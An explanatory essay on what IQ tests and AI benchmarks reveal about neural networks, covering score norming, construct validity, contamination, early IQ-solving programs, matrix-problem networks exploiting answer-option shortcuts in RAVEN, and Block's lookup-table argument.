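# What IQ tests and capability benchmarks show about neural networks

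## What are IQ tests and AI benchmarks, and what is a score meant to show?

IQ tests and AI benchmarks are sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Psychologists designed IQ tests to compare people with one another. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. People now cite both as evidence of the capabilities of neural networks, the type of program behind ChatGPT and most other current AI. A network may score highly because it has the ability the test was meant to detect, because it has learned a narrow skill at one type of question, or because its training data contained the answers. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of how test makers build the tests and what they assume when they interpret a score.

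### From answers to an IQ score

Early IQ tests divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, hence the name "intelligence quotient". Modern IQ scores instead show how a person ranks against a reference group on a set of questions, using a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. Someone who does better than 84% of people of the same age scores about 115, and someone who does better than 98% scores about 130. IQ points are not units of ability in the way that kilograms are units of mass.

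The Wechsler scales have been the most popular IQ tests for more than half a century. Before such a test goes on sale, its makers try the questions on small groups, drop or fix those that work badly, and then give the revised test to a large reference group. *Wechsler Memory Scale* (Wechsler, Drozdick and Puig, 2025) is the manual of a memory test that shares its reference group with the newest adult IQ test. The manual lists a pilot, a tryout, a standardization stage and a final check for biased questions.

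Winter, Trudel and Kaufman (2024), in *Wait, Where’s the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*, describe how this worked for that adult test, the WAIS-5. Between February 2023 and January 2024 examiners tested 2,020 people aged 16 to 90, with 180 in each age band up to 69 and 100 in each band above. The mix of sex, ethnicity, education and region closely matched the US census. Seven short tests make up the full IQ score, among them vocabulary, arranging blocks, ordering digits and completing matrices. The scores are stable: 201 people who took the test twice, about a month apart on average, produced a correlation of 0.93 between the two sittings. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores line up perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.)

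Because the score is a rank, it depends on who is in the reference group. Americans' performance on these tests rose by roughly 3 IQ points per decade for about a century, a trend called the Flynn effect, so comparing someone with an old reference group inflates their score. US guidelines for diagnosing intellectual disability correct for this by subtracting 0.3 points for each year since the test makers collected their reference data. In capital cases, this correction can determine whether a court may impose the death penalty. The rise may be slowing, since Winter and colleagues calculated only 1.2 points per decade from data on 186 people who took both the WAIS-5 and its predecessor.

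### A matrix problem

Much of the work on AI and IQ tests uses matrix problems in the style of Raven's Progressive Matrices. Each problem shows a grid of figures with one missing, and the test-taker picks the missing figure from several options. Raven's tests are the oldest and most widely used tests of nonverbal intelligence, according to *Validity of the Draw a Person*. The standard version has 60 problems with six or eight options each, and the raw score is the number correct.

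Here is an example in words. A grid has three rows and three columns, and the bottom right cell is empty.

- The top row contains triangles, the middle row circles and the bottom row hexagons.
- Inside each shape are some lines. In the top row, the first cell has a vertical line, the second has a horizontal line, and the third has both, making a cross. In the bottom row, the first cell has a line sloping left and the second a line sloping right.
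- Each cell also has a small arrow. Along every row it points up, then up and to the right, then directly right.

The missing figure is therefore a hexagon with an X inside and an arrow pointing right. To find it, a person has to notice three rules (the shape stays the same along a row, the lines add up, and the arrow turns by 45 degrees) and remember each one while looking for the next.

Pallentin, Danner and Rummel (2023), in *Construction and Validation of the HeiQ*, built a 48-problem test this way, combining two or three of eight such rules in every problem. They designed the wrong options carefully, because people can often find the answer without looking at the grid. Test writers tend to make wrong options by altering the right one, so the right one shares the most features with the rest, and a person can pick it out by counting features. Counting identifies the answer unambiguously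 for about half the problems in Raven's advanced test and 75% of those in one Viennese test. Such a trick is a shortcut, meaning a rule that gives right answers on a particular test without the reasoning the test was meant to require. In a three-rule problem on the new test, the eight options cover every combination of rules applied rightly and wrongly. In the example above, four options would have a hexagon and four some other shape, so counting features would not reveal the answer.

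### Why psychologists infer something general

The case that completing grids of hexagons measures something about a person's mind is empirical, since the link is not obvious. People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on quite different ones, and their scores also correlate with results outside the testing room.

In the same study, scores on the new matrix test correlated at 0.81 with Raven's advanced matrices, which is unsurprising since the two tests look alike. They also correlated at 0.73 with a general intelligence test that includes verbal and numerical reasoning, and at 0.58 with a broader one that covers memory, speed and creativity. *Does working memory training in children need to be adaptive?* gives correlations of 0.50 to 0.70 between Raven's standard matrices and the Wechsler and Stanford–Binet tests. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor,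 a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation between different tests.

Participants under 24 who did better on the matrices also had better final school grades. The correlation was 0.48, which means the test score accounts for about 23% of the variation in grades (0.48 squared). The correlation was strong for mathematics (0.48 among everyone who reported subject grades), weak for German (0.20) and indistinguishable from zero for art. Pallentin and colleagues also cite earlier research in which this kind of reasoning was among the best predictors of educational achievement and job performance. Their own sample is less than ideal, since 84% were university students and the comparison with Raven's test used only 76 people, but correlations of this kind are common in the literature.

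To get from right and wrong answers to an ability, Pallentin and colleagues used a Rasch model, which gives each person an ability θ and each question a difficulty σ. The chance of a correct answer is then

P(correct) = e^(θ − σ) / (1 + e^(θ − σ))

A person whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a person one unit above it has about a 73% chance. The formula uses no other information about the person, so it assumes that people of equal ability have the same chance on each question, whatever group they come from. This assumption is called measurement invariance, and researchers have to check it again for any new type of test-taker.

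### How networks learn, and what a benchmark is

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights. A computer gives the network an example, such as an image of a handwritten digit, and measures the error in its output against the right answer. It then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it. It repeats this for a great many examples. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. Developers then train it further on instructions, worked problems and feedback.

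Under this procedure, a network can reduce its error just as well by storing the examples as by learning the rule behind them. So researchers train the network on the training data and score it on separate test data that it has not seen. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the one simple trick that machine learning depends on.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four components of a classic benchmark: a problem, a standard dataset divided into training and test parts, a metric for scoring, and a public leaderboard. The US defence research agency DARPA adopted this approach in the late 1980s, after years of grand promises from AI researchers had left it unable to tell whether the field was making progress. A famous later example is MNIST, in which a program must identify the digit in an image. The best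 methods now reach about 99.87% accuracy, and researchers regard it as solved.

What does a test score of this kind establish? In Freiesleben and Zezulka's notation, the average error of a model f on n test items is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is a question, yᵢ the right answer, and ℓ the penalty, for instance 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. The quantity of interest is the expected error R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average over all the items that might have come from the same source. The average error is a good estimate of the expected error if the test items played no part in making the model, if they are independent draws from a single source, and if there are enough of them. The number of items is easy to deal with. A model that gets 80% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, which falls to about 2.5 points with 1,000 questions.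 Independence from the model is much harder to guarantee for language models, because their training data covers a large part of the public web and may include the test questions themselves (contamination).

Unlike an IQ score, a benchmark score is usually just the percentage of correct answers, so a score of 84% does not mean that a model did better than 84% of people or other models.

### Construct validity

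Even when all those conditions hold, they support only a claim about how a model would do on more questions from the same source. Developers generally want to claim something broader, for example that the model is good at reasoning. Whether a score supports that broader claim depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures what its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where testers needed a way to judge measures of qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as personality.

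Several kinds of evidence can support a test's validity. A test has content validity if its questions cover the important parts of the quality being tested. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest that many benchmarks borrow from. Contestants may not use calculators, so the problem writers choose numbers that are easy to work with, and a high score is little evidence of skill at arithmetic with awkward numbers. Predictive validity means that scores forecast later results, as people's matrix scores forecast their job performance. Convergent validity means that scores agree with those from other tests of the same quality, while discriminant validity means that they agree less with scores from tests of something else.

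Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied these last two checks to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, eight of which they later dropped for technical reasons. Benchmarks labelled "reasoning" ranked the models in similar orders, as convergent validity requires. But they agreed about as well with benchmarks labelled "knowledge", so the two labels do not correspond to separate qualities in these data. One benchmark, BBQ, looked mislabelled. It is meant to detect social bias with questions such as who is strong, Maria or John, given only that they go to the gym together. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may get this wrong because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ tracked the reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other tests of bias.

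A more favorable interpretation of the overlap between reasoning and knowledge is that both could reflect a general ability. Among people, similar overlap between tests is the main evidence for a general factor, and Desai and colleagues note that they did not adjust for a general dimension of ability among models.

### Three readings of a score

Suppose a model solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) uses olympiad problems to show how differently people can interpret such a result.

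The narrowest interpretation of a score is that the model got, say, 75% of these particular problems right. To accept that, a reader needs to trust the answer key and know the conditions, such as how many attempts the model had and whether it could use tools.

A reader might also take the score as a prediction about other tasks, for instance that the model will do well on linear algebra questions from a textbook. Supporting that prediction takes evidence that scores on the two tests are linked, ideally from models that have taken both. If olympiad scores reliably predict textbook scores, they are useful for that purpose even if nobody agrees on what olympiad problems measure.

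The most ambitious interpretation of a score is that it measures an underlying ability, such as mathematical reasoning at the level of a human expert. To support this interpretation, researchers have to define the ability, show that the problems cover it, show that the results match those of other tests of it, and rule out rival explanations such as memory for similar problems. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that, in general, researchers need more evidence when there is a wider gap between what they measured and what they claim.

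The same answers can therefore support one claim but not another. Salaudeen and colleagues quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." So it makes little sense to call a benchmark valid or invalid before saying what its score is meant to show. GPQA consists of expert-written multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A GPQA score is decent evidence of how well a model answers questions of that type. It is much weaker evidence of general reasoning, although developers have presented it as a proxy for "graduate-level reasoning".

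### How often benchmark makers supply the evidence

Bean and colleagues studied how benchmark makers handle this in practice. They started with 46,114 articles published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened out the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 522. Human reviewers then kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

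Twenty-nine experts then recorded what quality each article's benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks were used to measure it, how they were scored, and what the article claimed. Most articles had a single main reviewer. For a random sample of 46 articles that each had two reviewers, agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages are best treated as approximate.

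| What the reviewers looked for | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| A definition of the quality measured | 78.2% |
| Some evidence or argument that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| A comparison with other benchmarks of similar qualities | 35.2% |
| A comparison with human performance | 32.4% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Even among the articles that gave a definition, 47.8% were about a quality whose meaning is contested, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% relied entirely on questions that were easy to obtain.

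*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites these findings to argue that the lack of validation makes many benchmarks "largely useless". That seems too strong, because the review recorded what authors wrote, and a benchmark may work well even if its authors never defended it. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released outside conferences, which may be better or worse.

GSM8K, a popular benchmark, consists of grade-school math word problems, and its makers presented it as a probe of informal reasoning. Bean and colleagues judged it generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school math, though they noted that contamination had probably raised scores over time. They were less comfortable treating those scores as evidence of logical reasoning, which the benchmark's makers had done little to justify.

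## What happened when programs were built or trained to solve IQ-test questions?

Computer scientists have written programs for IQ-test questions since the early 1960s, and these programs are a fairly direct way to check what a score requires. Anyone can read a short program's code to see how it finds its answers, while a person's answers don't reveal how the person found them. If a program that plainly lacks general ability gets an average score, then an average score alone doesn't show general ability, at least in programs. The main experiments ran from the 1960s to 2021. Their scores don't show how good AI is now, but the problems they exposed in interpreting scores remain.

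### Two hand-written programs

*A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric-Analogy Problems* (Evans, 1964) described ANALOGY, a program for questions of the form "figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of these five figures?" Evans chose these questions partly because they appeared on college admission tests and were widely thought to require considerable intelligence.

In one question, figure A shows a triangle with a rectangle inside it and a dot above it. In figure B the dot has gone and the rectangle is to the left of the triangle. Figure C shows a different closed shape with a Z inside it and a dot above it. Evans entered each figure by hand, as a list of coordinates for its lines, curves and dots. The program then took these steps:

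1. It split each figure into separate objects and calculated how they were related, for example that the rectangle was inside the triangle.
2. It looked for objects that matched across figures, allowing for rotation, reflection and changes of size.
3. It wrote a rule that turned A into B, which here was to remove the dot and move the inner object to the left of the outer one.
4. For each option that the rule might fit, it dropped details from the rule until the same rule also turned C into that option.
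5. It chose the option whose rule had kept the most detail.

The program eliminated two options early because they had the wrong number of objects. Of the other three, one still had the Z inside the shape, and another still had the dot but not the Z. The program chose the third, which had the Z to the left of the shape and no dot. Everyone Evans consulted also chose it.

Evans estimated that ANALOGY could solve 15 to 20 questions on a 30-question test. This was an informed guess, because the program had never taken a complete test. Median scores among college-bound students ranged from 17 in ninth grade to 20 in twelfth. On at least one question, the program chose a different answer from the one most people favored.

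ANALOGY solved the questions by finding a rule and applying it, but Evans had to describe the figures for it. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a student who gets 18 of these questions right will probably also do fairly well on a vocabulary test. The same score from ANALOGY gives no reason to expect other abilities, because the program could do nothing except answer these questions.

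Interest in such programs then faded for about twenty years, according to *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems*, a survey of about thirty of them by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues. One program that later attracted attention, presented in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003), was deliberately simple, with about 960 lines of Perl code. It was an undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester, as Dowe and Hernández-Orallo explained in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (2012).

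The program identified the type of question by searching for keywords. For example, it treated a question as a number sequence if the text contained "what", "which" or "insert" together with "number" or "sequence". It then applied a method written for that type.

| Question type | Example | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a sequence | 3 6 12 24 ? | Check whether the sequence fits one of several common patterns, such as adding or multiplying by a fixed number, and extend it |
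| Find letters that complete several words | (..)de, (..)ke, (..)lt, (..)trix | Search a list of 25,143 words for letters that work in every case (here "ma") |
| Pictures, grids, codes, directions, comparisons, odd one out | | None. Where the program could not take a question with n options, Sanghi and Dowe credited it with 1/n of a point, the average result of guessing |

Sanghi and Dowe ran it on twelve tests, eight of them from a popular book by the psychologist Hans Eysenck.

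| Test | IQ score |
|---|---|
| A.C.E. I.Q. Test | 108 |
| Eysenck tests 1 to 4 | 107.5, 107.5, 101, 103.25 |
| Eysenck tests 5 to 8 | 107.5, 95, 112.5, 110 |
| Testedich.de | 84 |
| I.Q. Test from Norway | 60 |
| I.Q. Test Labs | 59 |
| Average | 96.27 |

These scores should be discounted somewhat. Sanghi and Dowe retyped most of the questions into a form the program could handle, and a small change in wording could make it fail. The tests came from books and websites, and it is unclear how carefully their makers had calibrated the scores against a proper reference group of people. The program's score of 96 therefore can't be treated as an IQ in the psychologist's sense.

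Sanghi and Dowe's program, which extended sequences and looked up words, reached an average score on several published IQ tests. Its skills were test-specific, meaning that they raised its score without carrying over to other tasks that need the same ability. The spread of its results is a sign of this. Sanghi and Dowe remarked that it would be abnormal to score above 120 on one IQ test and below 50 on another, and their program's scores ranged from 59 to 112.5. It did well where the questions leaned towards mathematics and patterns, and badly where they required language or general knowledge. It could answer two or three types of question but lacked the other abilities that usually accompany that skill in people.

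### Detterman's challenge and the reply

In 2011 IBM's program Watson beat human champions at the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. In *A challenge to Watson*, Detterman (2011) responded that researchers who study human intelligence would construct a new set of tests that could give any computer an IQ score. At the first of two levels, programmers could supply data and add methods for organising it afterwards. At the second, they would have to supply all the methods before the data, and the program would have to organise the data by itself, as people do. Detterman held that only a computer that passed the second level could count as "truly intelligent", and he doubted that anyone would take up the challenge soon.

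Dowe and Hernández-Orallo replied that someone had already done this in 2003. They conceded that the Perl program might qualify only for the first level, because its programmer knew which types of question to expect. It had still passed tests it had not seen beforehand. They added that they had never meant to show that the program was intelligent. They took its success as evidence that ordinary IQ tests are unsuitable for machines.

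Dowe and Hernández-Orallo agreed that psychologists could easily choose IQ questions that such a program cannot answer, but they compared the result to a CAPTCHA, the puzzle of distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. A CAPTCHA relies on a task that people can do and current software cannot, so its designers have to replace it whenever software catches up. Passing one is poor evidence of intelligence, because reading distorted letters takes hardly any thought. IQ questions chosen because machines failed them would separate people from the machines of that year, but would not necessarily measure intelligence any better.

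The reply also pointed out that ordinary IQ tests leave out some important elements of intelligence because nearly all people share them. Tests for young children, people with intellectual disabilities and animals cover some of these elements. A tester who gives a machine an adult IQ test assumes that the machine has every element that the test leaves out.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's most technical argument concerned the reference group, the people whose answers psychologists use not only to rank test-takers but also to establish how difficult each question is and how closely it tracks the general factor. Yang and Kunda (2023), in *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*, explain how much Raven's design relied on this calibration. The problems go from easy to hard, so someone who fails one is less likely to solve those after it, and the series works somewhat like a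 ruler. But a programmer can write a program that fails the easy problems and solves the hard ones. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo saw no natural population of machines from which to calculate new difficulties, and thought it unclear whether machines have a general factor.

They noted, for example, that simple programs can complete a series, a task closely related to the general factor in people, while reading distorted letters, which presumably has little to do with that factor, was hard for the software of 2012.

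Their alternative was a "universal" test for people, animals and machines, with difficulty calculated mathematically instead of from people's results. Hernández-Orallo had co-designed an early version, the C-test, in the 1990s. It asked people to complete sequences, and the difficulty of each sequence was roughly the number of instructions in the shortest program that could generate it. People's scores on the C-test correlated strongly with their scores on some IQ tests. But the Perl program scored slightly better than people on it, so defining difficulty precisely had evidently not stopped a narrow program from doing well. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo wrote that a "fatal torpedo" had hit their research plan.

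They accepted much of Detterman's case. They agreed that chess and quiz shows are poor measures of machine intelligence, that some IQ tests are much better than anything AI researchers had developed, and that IQ tests work very well for people. They also thought most of the techniques psychologists use would work for machines with some revision.

The CAPTCHA argument seems to me the strongest of these, though it applies only where current machines' failures determine the choice of questions.

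The argument about reference groups has weakened because researchers now test dozens of AI models on the same benchmarks and can calculate how the scores correlate, as Desai and colleagues did. Researchers still have to choose which models belong in the group, and the answer changes every few months.

### A verbal IQ test for young children

In *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test*, Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues (2015) used the verbal part of a commercial Wechsler test for children aged four to seven, whereas Sanghi and Dowe had taken their tests from popular books and websites. The questions were open-ended, while most earlier programs had picked from multiple-choice options or filled in a number or letter. A psychologist on the team scored the answers using the official guide.

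The system tested was ConceptNet 4, a database of common-sense statements that volunteers had entered through a website. Each statement links two concepts by one of about twenty relations, as in "a fawn is a deer". A companion program compressed the database and used it to estimate which statements best fitted a set of concepts. The team wrote fewer than 500 lines of code to turn test questions into searches. They developed this code on their own questions and settled on a method before running the real ones.

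ConceptNet's scores varied between the five subtests, on which four-year-olds average 10 with a standard deviation of 3. It scored 13 for defining words and for saying what two things have in common, 10 for general information, and 7 for guessing a word from clues and for comprehension, which consists mostly of "why" questions.

Three of the subtests make up the standard verbal IQ. IQ is scored relative to age, so the team had to choose an age for the database. Scored as a four-year-old, it had a verbal IQ of 100, which is average. Scored as a five-year-old it had 88, and as a seven-year-old 72. The score also depended on which subtests were used. With its three best subtests, ConceptNet ranked in the 79th percentile of four-year-olds, and with its three worst it ranked in the 21st, a difference of roughly 24 IQ points.

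The system's wrong answers were unlike a child's. Ohlsson and colleagues could not publish the real questions, so they gave examples from their own set of questions. When asked why people wear sunscreen in summer, the system answered that sunscreen is used for "box". When the clues described a big yellowish-brown cat that lives in Africa and has a mane if it is male, its top five answers were dog, farm, creature, home and cat. An early version also gave "blue" as the color of nearly everything, because the database linked "blue" so strongly to "color".

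Ohlsson and colleagues warned against concluding that ConceptNet had the verbal abilities of a four-year-old, and their warning seems right. An average four-year-old scores 100 with fairly even skills, while ConceptNet reached that score with strong recall of word associations and very weak common sense. The subtest scores were more useful than the total because they showed what the system was bad at.

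This kind of specialisation was common. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found that very few of the programs in their survey handled more than one kind of test, and that many had parts of the solution built in. Adding more question types to a test does not necessarily prevent this, because a programmer can write a specialised method for each type and a small program that sends every question to the right method. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues called this the "big switch" approach, and they recommended using software to generate new test problems of many different kinds, so that nobody could prepare a solution to each.

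### Networks trained on matrix problems

Problem generators also made it possible to train neural networks on IQ-test questions. Writing matrix problems by hand is slow, and test makers may discard up to half of them after trying them on people. In 1986 Hornke and Habon gave university students a recipe for combining shapes and rules, and the students produced 648 problems. Yang and Kunda write that systems that learn from data raised the demand for such problems from hundreds to millions.

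In *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018) at the AI company DeepMind used their own generator to make 1.2 million matrix problems for training and 200,000 for testing. Even people can invalidate an IQ test by preparing too much, since they may learn shortcuts. Barrett and colleagues thought the risk was greater for networks, which can memorise a great deal and exploit superficial statistical patterns.

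A shortcut, such as counting features in the options, differs from the narrow skill of the Perl program. The program extends 3 6 12 24 by doubling, as the question requires, even if it can do little else. A shortcut gives the right answer for the wrong reason, and works only as long as the questions share some accidental regularity. Researchers can test for a shortcut by changing that regularity while keeping the reasoning the same, to see whether the score falls, or by hiding the information that the reasoning needs, to see whether the score stays high.

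Barrett and colleagues generated each problem from one to four rules. Each rule had three parts, which were a relation, a type of object and an attribute. For example, "progression, shape, color" means that the shapes get steadily darker or lighter along a row or column. There were 29 workable combinations. Because the team knew which parts made up each problem, they could leave particular parts out of the training problems and put them in the test.

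Their best network placed each of the eight options in the empty cell in turn, compared every pair of cells in the completed grid, and combined the comparisons into a score for that option. It then chose the highest-scoring option. On new problems of the same kind as the training ones, it got 62.6% right, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Standard image-recognition networks got between 33% and 42%.

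The team then trained the network again for each of several harder tests. The table's middle column shows accuracy on new problems like the training problems in each condition.

| What was new in the test problems | Problems like the training ones | Problems with the new feature |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes and shades between the familiar ones | 79.0% | 64.4% |
| Pairs of familiar rules that had never appeared together | 63.9% | 41.9% |
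| Rules that had never appeared | 63.4% | 19.0% |
| Sizes and shades outside the familiar range | 69.3% | 17.2% |
| Rules about the type of line | 59.5% | 14.4% |
| Rules about the color of shapes | 59.1% | 12.5% |

The network did reasonably well on in-between values and had some success with new combinations of familiar rules. It failed almost completely when it had to apply a familiar relation to an unfamiliar attribute. In the test shown in the last row, the training problems included rules about the color of lines, but the network did no better than chance on rules about the color of shapes. Barrett and colleagues point out that a person who could apply a rule to one could almost certainly apply it to the other.

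The result for sizes and shades outside the familiar range is harder to interpret. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the network may not have perceived these values properly, in which case the problem was partly in its vision, not only in its reasoning.

Barrett and colleagues trained their network to answer each problem and to name the relations, objects and attributes in it. In *Unsupervised Abstract Reasoning for Raven's Problem Matrices* (2021), Zhuo, Huang and Kankanhalli later compared several other networks on the same problems.

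| Network | Problems like the training ones | Sizes and shades outside the familiar range |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues' network | 62.6% | 17.2% |
| The same, also trained to name the rules | 76.9% | 15.5% |
| MXGNet, also trained on the rules | 89.6% | 18.4% |
| Chance | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Accuracy on familiar problems rose by 27 percentage points, while accuracy outside the familiar range barely changed. Someone who looked only at the results for familiar problems would have concluded that abstract reasoning was improving rapidly. Training on the rules did raise accuracy on new pairs of familiar rules from 41.9% to 56.3%, so the improvement extended beyond problems of exactly the same kind.

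These results are difficult to compare with human scores because people come to such a test without hundreds of thousands of practice problems. Barrett and colleagues declined to publish a human average for this reason. Practice evidently matters for people too, since in informal trials those with a lot of experience of these tests could score above 80%, while newcomers often could not answer all the questions.

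### How RAVEN's wrong options gave away the answer

In 2019, researchers released RAVEN, a dataset of 70,000 generated matrix problems. Its problems are more complicated than DeepMind's, averaging about six rules each instead of 1.4. Within a few years, networks were scoring above 90% on it, compared with about 84% for people. But the answer options were flawed because the generator made the wrong ones by altering the right one, which left a clue to which was correct.

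For example, suppose the missing figure is a medium gray triangle, and the generator makes each of the seven wrong options by changing one feature of that triangle.

| Option | Shape | Size | Shade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | circle | medium | gray |
| B | triangle | medium | black |
| C | triangle | small | gray |
| D | triangle | medium | gray |
| E | square | medium | gray |
| F | triangle | large | gray |
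| G | pentagon | medium | gray |
| H | triangle | medium | white |

A test-taker who never sees the grid can still find the answer by counting. Five of the eight options are triangles, six are medium and six are gray. Only option D has the most common value in every column, so D is the answer. Pallentin and colleagues described the same weakness in matrix tests for people, but a network is more likely to exploit it thoroughly. Training reinforces whatever reduces the error, and across tens of thousands of problems, counting features may be far easier to learn than six rules about a grid.

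Balancing the answer options removes the clue, and Pallentin and colleagues did this in their own test. Hu and colleagues rebuilt RAVEN's options to remove the clue and called the new version I-RAVEN. Zhuo and colleagues report scores on both RAVEN and I-RAVEN.

| Network | RAVEN | I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|
| DCNet | 93.6% | 49.4% |
| CoPINet | 91.4% | 46.1% |
| LEN | 72.9% | 41.4% |
| Simple image-recognition network | 37.0% | 13.3% |
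| NCD, trained without the answers | 37.0% | 48.2% |
| Chance | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The two best networks on the original dataset lost nearly half their score. The simple image-recognition network's score fell almost to chance, which suggests that nearly all of its success had come from the answer options.

The rebuilt options seem to have been harder for networks that had learned to compare options, but easier for a method that compared rows. That method, Zhuo and colleagues' own NCD, scored 11 points higher on the rebuilt dataset. NCD is trained without the correct answers. It puts each option into the third row and picks the one that makes this row most similar to the first two, so it has to use the grid. Zhuo and colleagues' explanation for the higher score is that the right answer in RAVEN closely resembles the wrong ones, and that a method trained without answers struggles to tell them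 apart.

The RAVEN results therefore show that a network can beat the human average on a matrix test partly without using the matrix. These networks may have learned more than that shortcut, since DCNet still scored 49.4% on the rebuilt version, about four times the chance level. A network that Hu and colleagues designed reached 60.8%.

### Checking whether a network used a shortcut

A dataset can contain a shortcut that a particular network doesn't use. Barrett and colleagues tested their own dataset for a shortcut by training a network that saw only the eight answer options. It scored 22.4%, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing, so the options contained some clue to the answer, though a much weaker one than RAVEN's.

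That clue cannot explain their best network's scores. On problems with in-between sizes and shades, the network given only the options scored 18.4%, while the one also given the grid scored 64.4%. On new pairs of familiar rules, the scores were 15.0% and 41.9%. When the version trained to name the rules identified the relation in a problem correctly, it chose the right answer 86.8% of the time, compared with 32.1% when it got the relation wrong. Barrett and colleagues concluded that networks can learn to apply abstract principles, "with important caveats". Their data support this for principles that the training problems had covered thoroughly.

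Raven's advanced test is also open to the counting trick, but people's scores on it still correlate well with their scores on quite different tests. A flawed question can measure something real if most test-takers do not exploit the flaw. The programs and networks in these experiments show that a high score is possible without general ability. Finding out whether another high-scoring system has that ability takes evidence about that system, such as its results when researchers hide the grid, change the attributes or set it a different kind of task.

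## Why does optimising for a test weaken what the score shows?

A high score is evidence of an ability only if systems without that ability rarely get one. Optimising for the test makes high scores more common among those systems, so a high score becomes weaker evidence of the ability. An extreme case is a machine that answers everything correctly by looking it up.

### Block's lookup table

In the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a machine that could pass an hour-long test without thinking. Its programmers list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and keep those in which the second party always replies sensibly. The list is finite because English has a limited number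 of words and people can type only so many in an hour. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might imagine what one person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say.

When the judge types a sentence, the machine only has to find the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, pick one at random and type out its next line. After the judge replies, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, and it repeats the process until the hour is up.

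Block concluded that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers thought of every clever remark it makes. He compared the machine to Jones, a chess player who takes on two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones seems to play brilliantly, but the games are no evidence of his own skill.

Block was arguing against defining intelligence as simply the capacity to reply sensibly to anything. A logically possible machine is enough to refute a definition, even if nobody could ever build it. But whether the table could be built matters a great deal to someone interpreting a real score.

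### How large the table has to be

For a published test with 35 questions and six options each, storing one answer takes log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. The whole answer key takes about 91 bits, less than a computer normally uses for a twelve-letter word. If the questions always come in the same order, a program with this key gets a perfect score without reading them.

Conversation is very different because there are so many possible conversations. Block considered a rough estimate of 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences. An hour-long conversation of 100 such sentences could then go 10^1500 ways, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* cites a later estimate of about 10^22278 entries for a conversation of 50 exchanges.

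Many tests fall in between, with a large but finite supply of questions. If a program has stored the answers to M of N possible questions and guesses the rest, its expected score on six-option questions is

M/N + (1 − M/N)/6

A system that had a million stored answers and guessed on all other questions would score 25% on random questions from a pool of ten million. With a pool of a trillion, it would score about 16.7%, the same as pure guessing.

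A high score on fresh questions from a vast pool therefore rules out simple retrieval, but not a trick, because one rule may work across the whole pool, as counting features did in RAVEN. Block anticipated something similar when he pointed out that most people misread things, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only had to match them could do so by combining a fairly small number of stored replies with tricks like those of ELIZA. That program, about 200 lines long, played a psychiatrist by reacting to keywords. If a user mentioned their father, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father.

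### Systems built to pass

Most real systems are neither lookup tables nor perfect reasoners, so it helps to know how they came to do well on a test. The researcher Stuart Armstrong illustrated this with a story about a school inspector who is impressed by a class of 14-year-olds. The pupils compare factions in the French Revolution, answer questions about prime numbers and play Mozart. The inspector then learns that the principal had expected these questions, and that for three years the school had taught only eighteenth-century France, number theory and Mozart's operas. The pupils' answers are still right, but they no longer give a fair idea of what else the pupils know.

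Armstrong applied this to the Turing test. Suppose engineers built a program to track rats across a city, and it unexpectedly passed. That would be strong evidence of general intelligence, because nobody had designed it for conversation. A program built to pass would be weaker evidence, because its engineers would have used whatever methods raised its chances. Armstrong thought this was a matter of degree, and that a longer and more complicated test would justify more confidence. Kaas (2023) makes the related point in *Transcendence* that passing the Turing test was originally a way to gather evidence about thinking machines and became a goal in itself.

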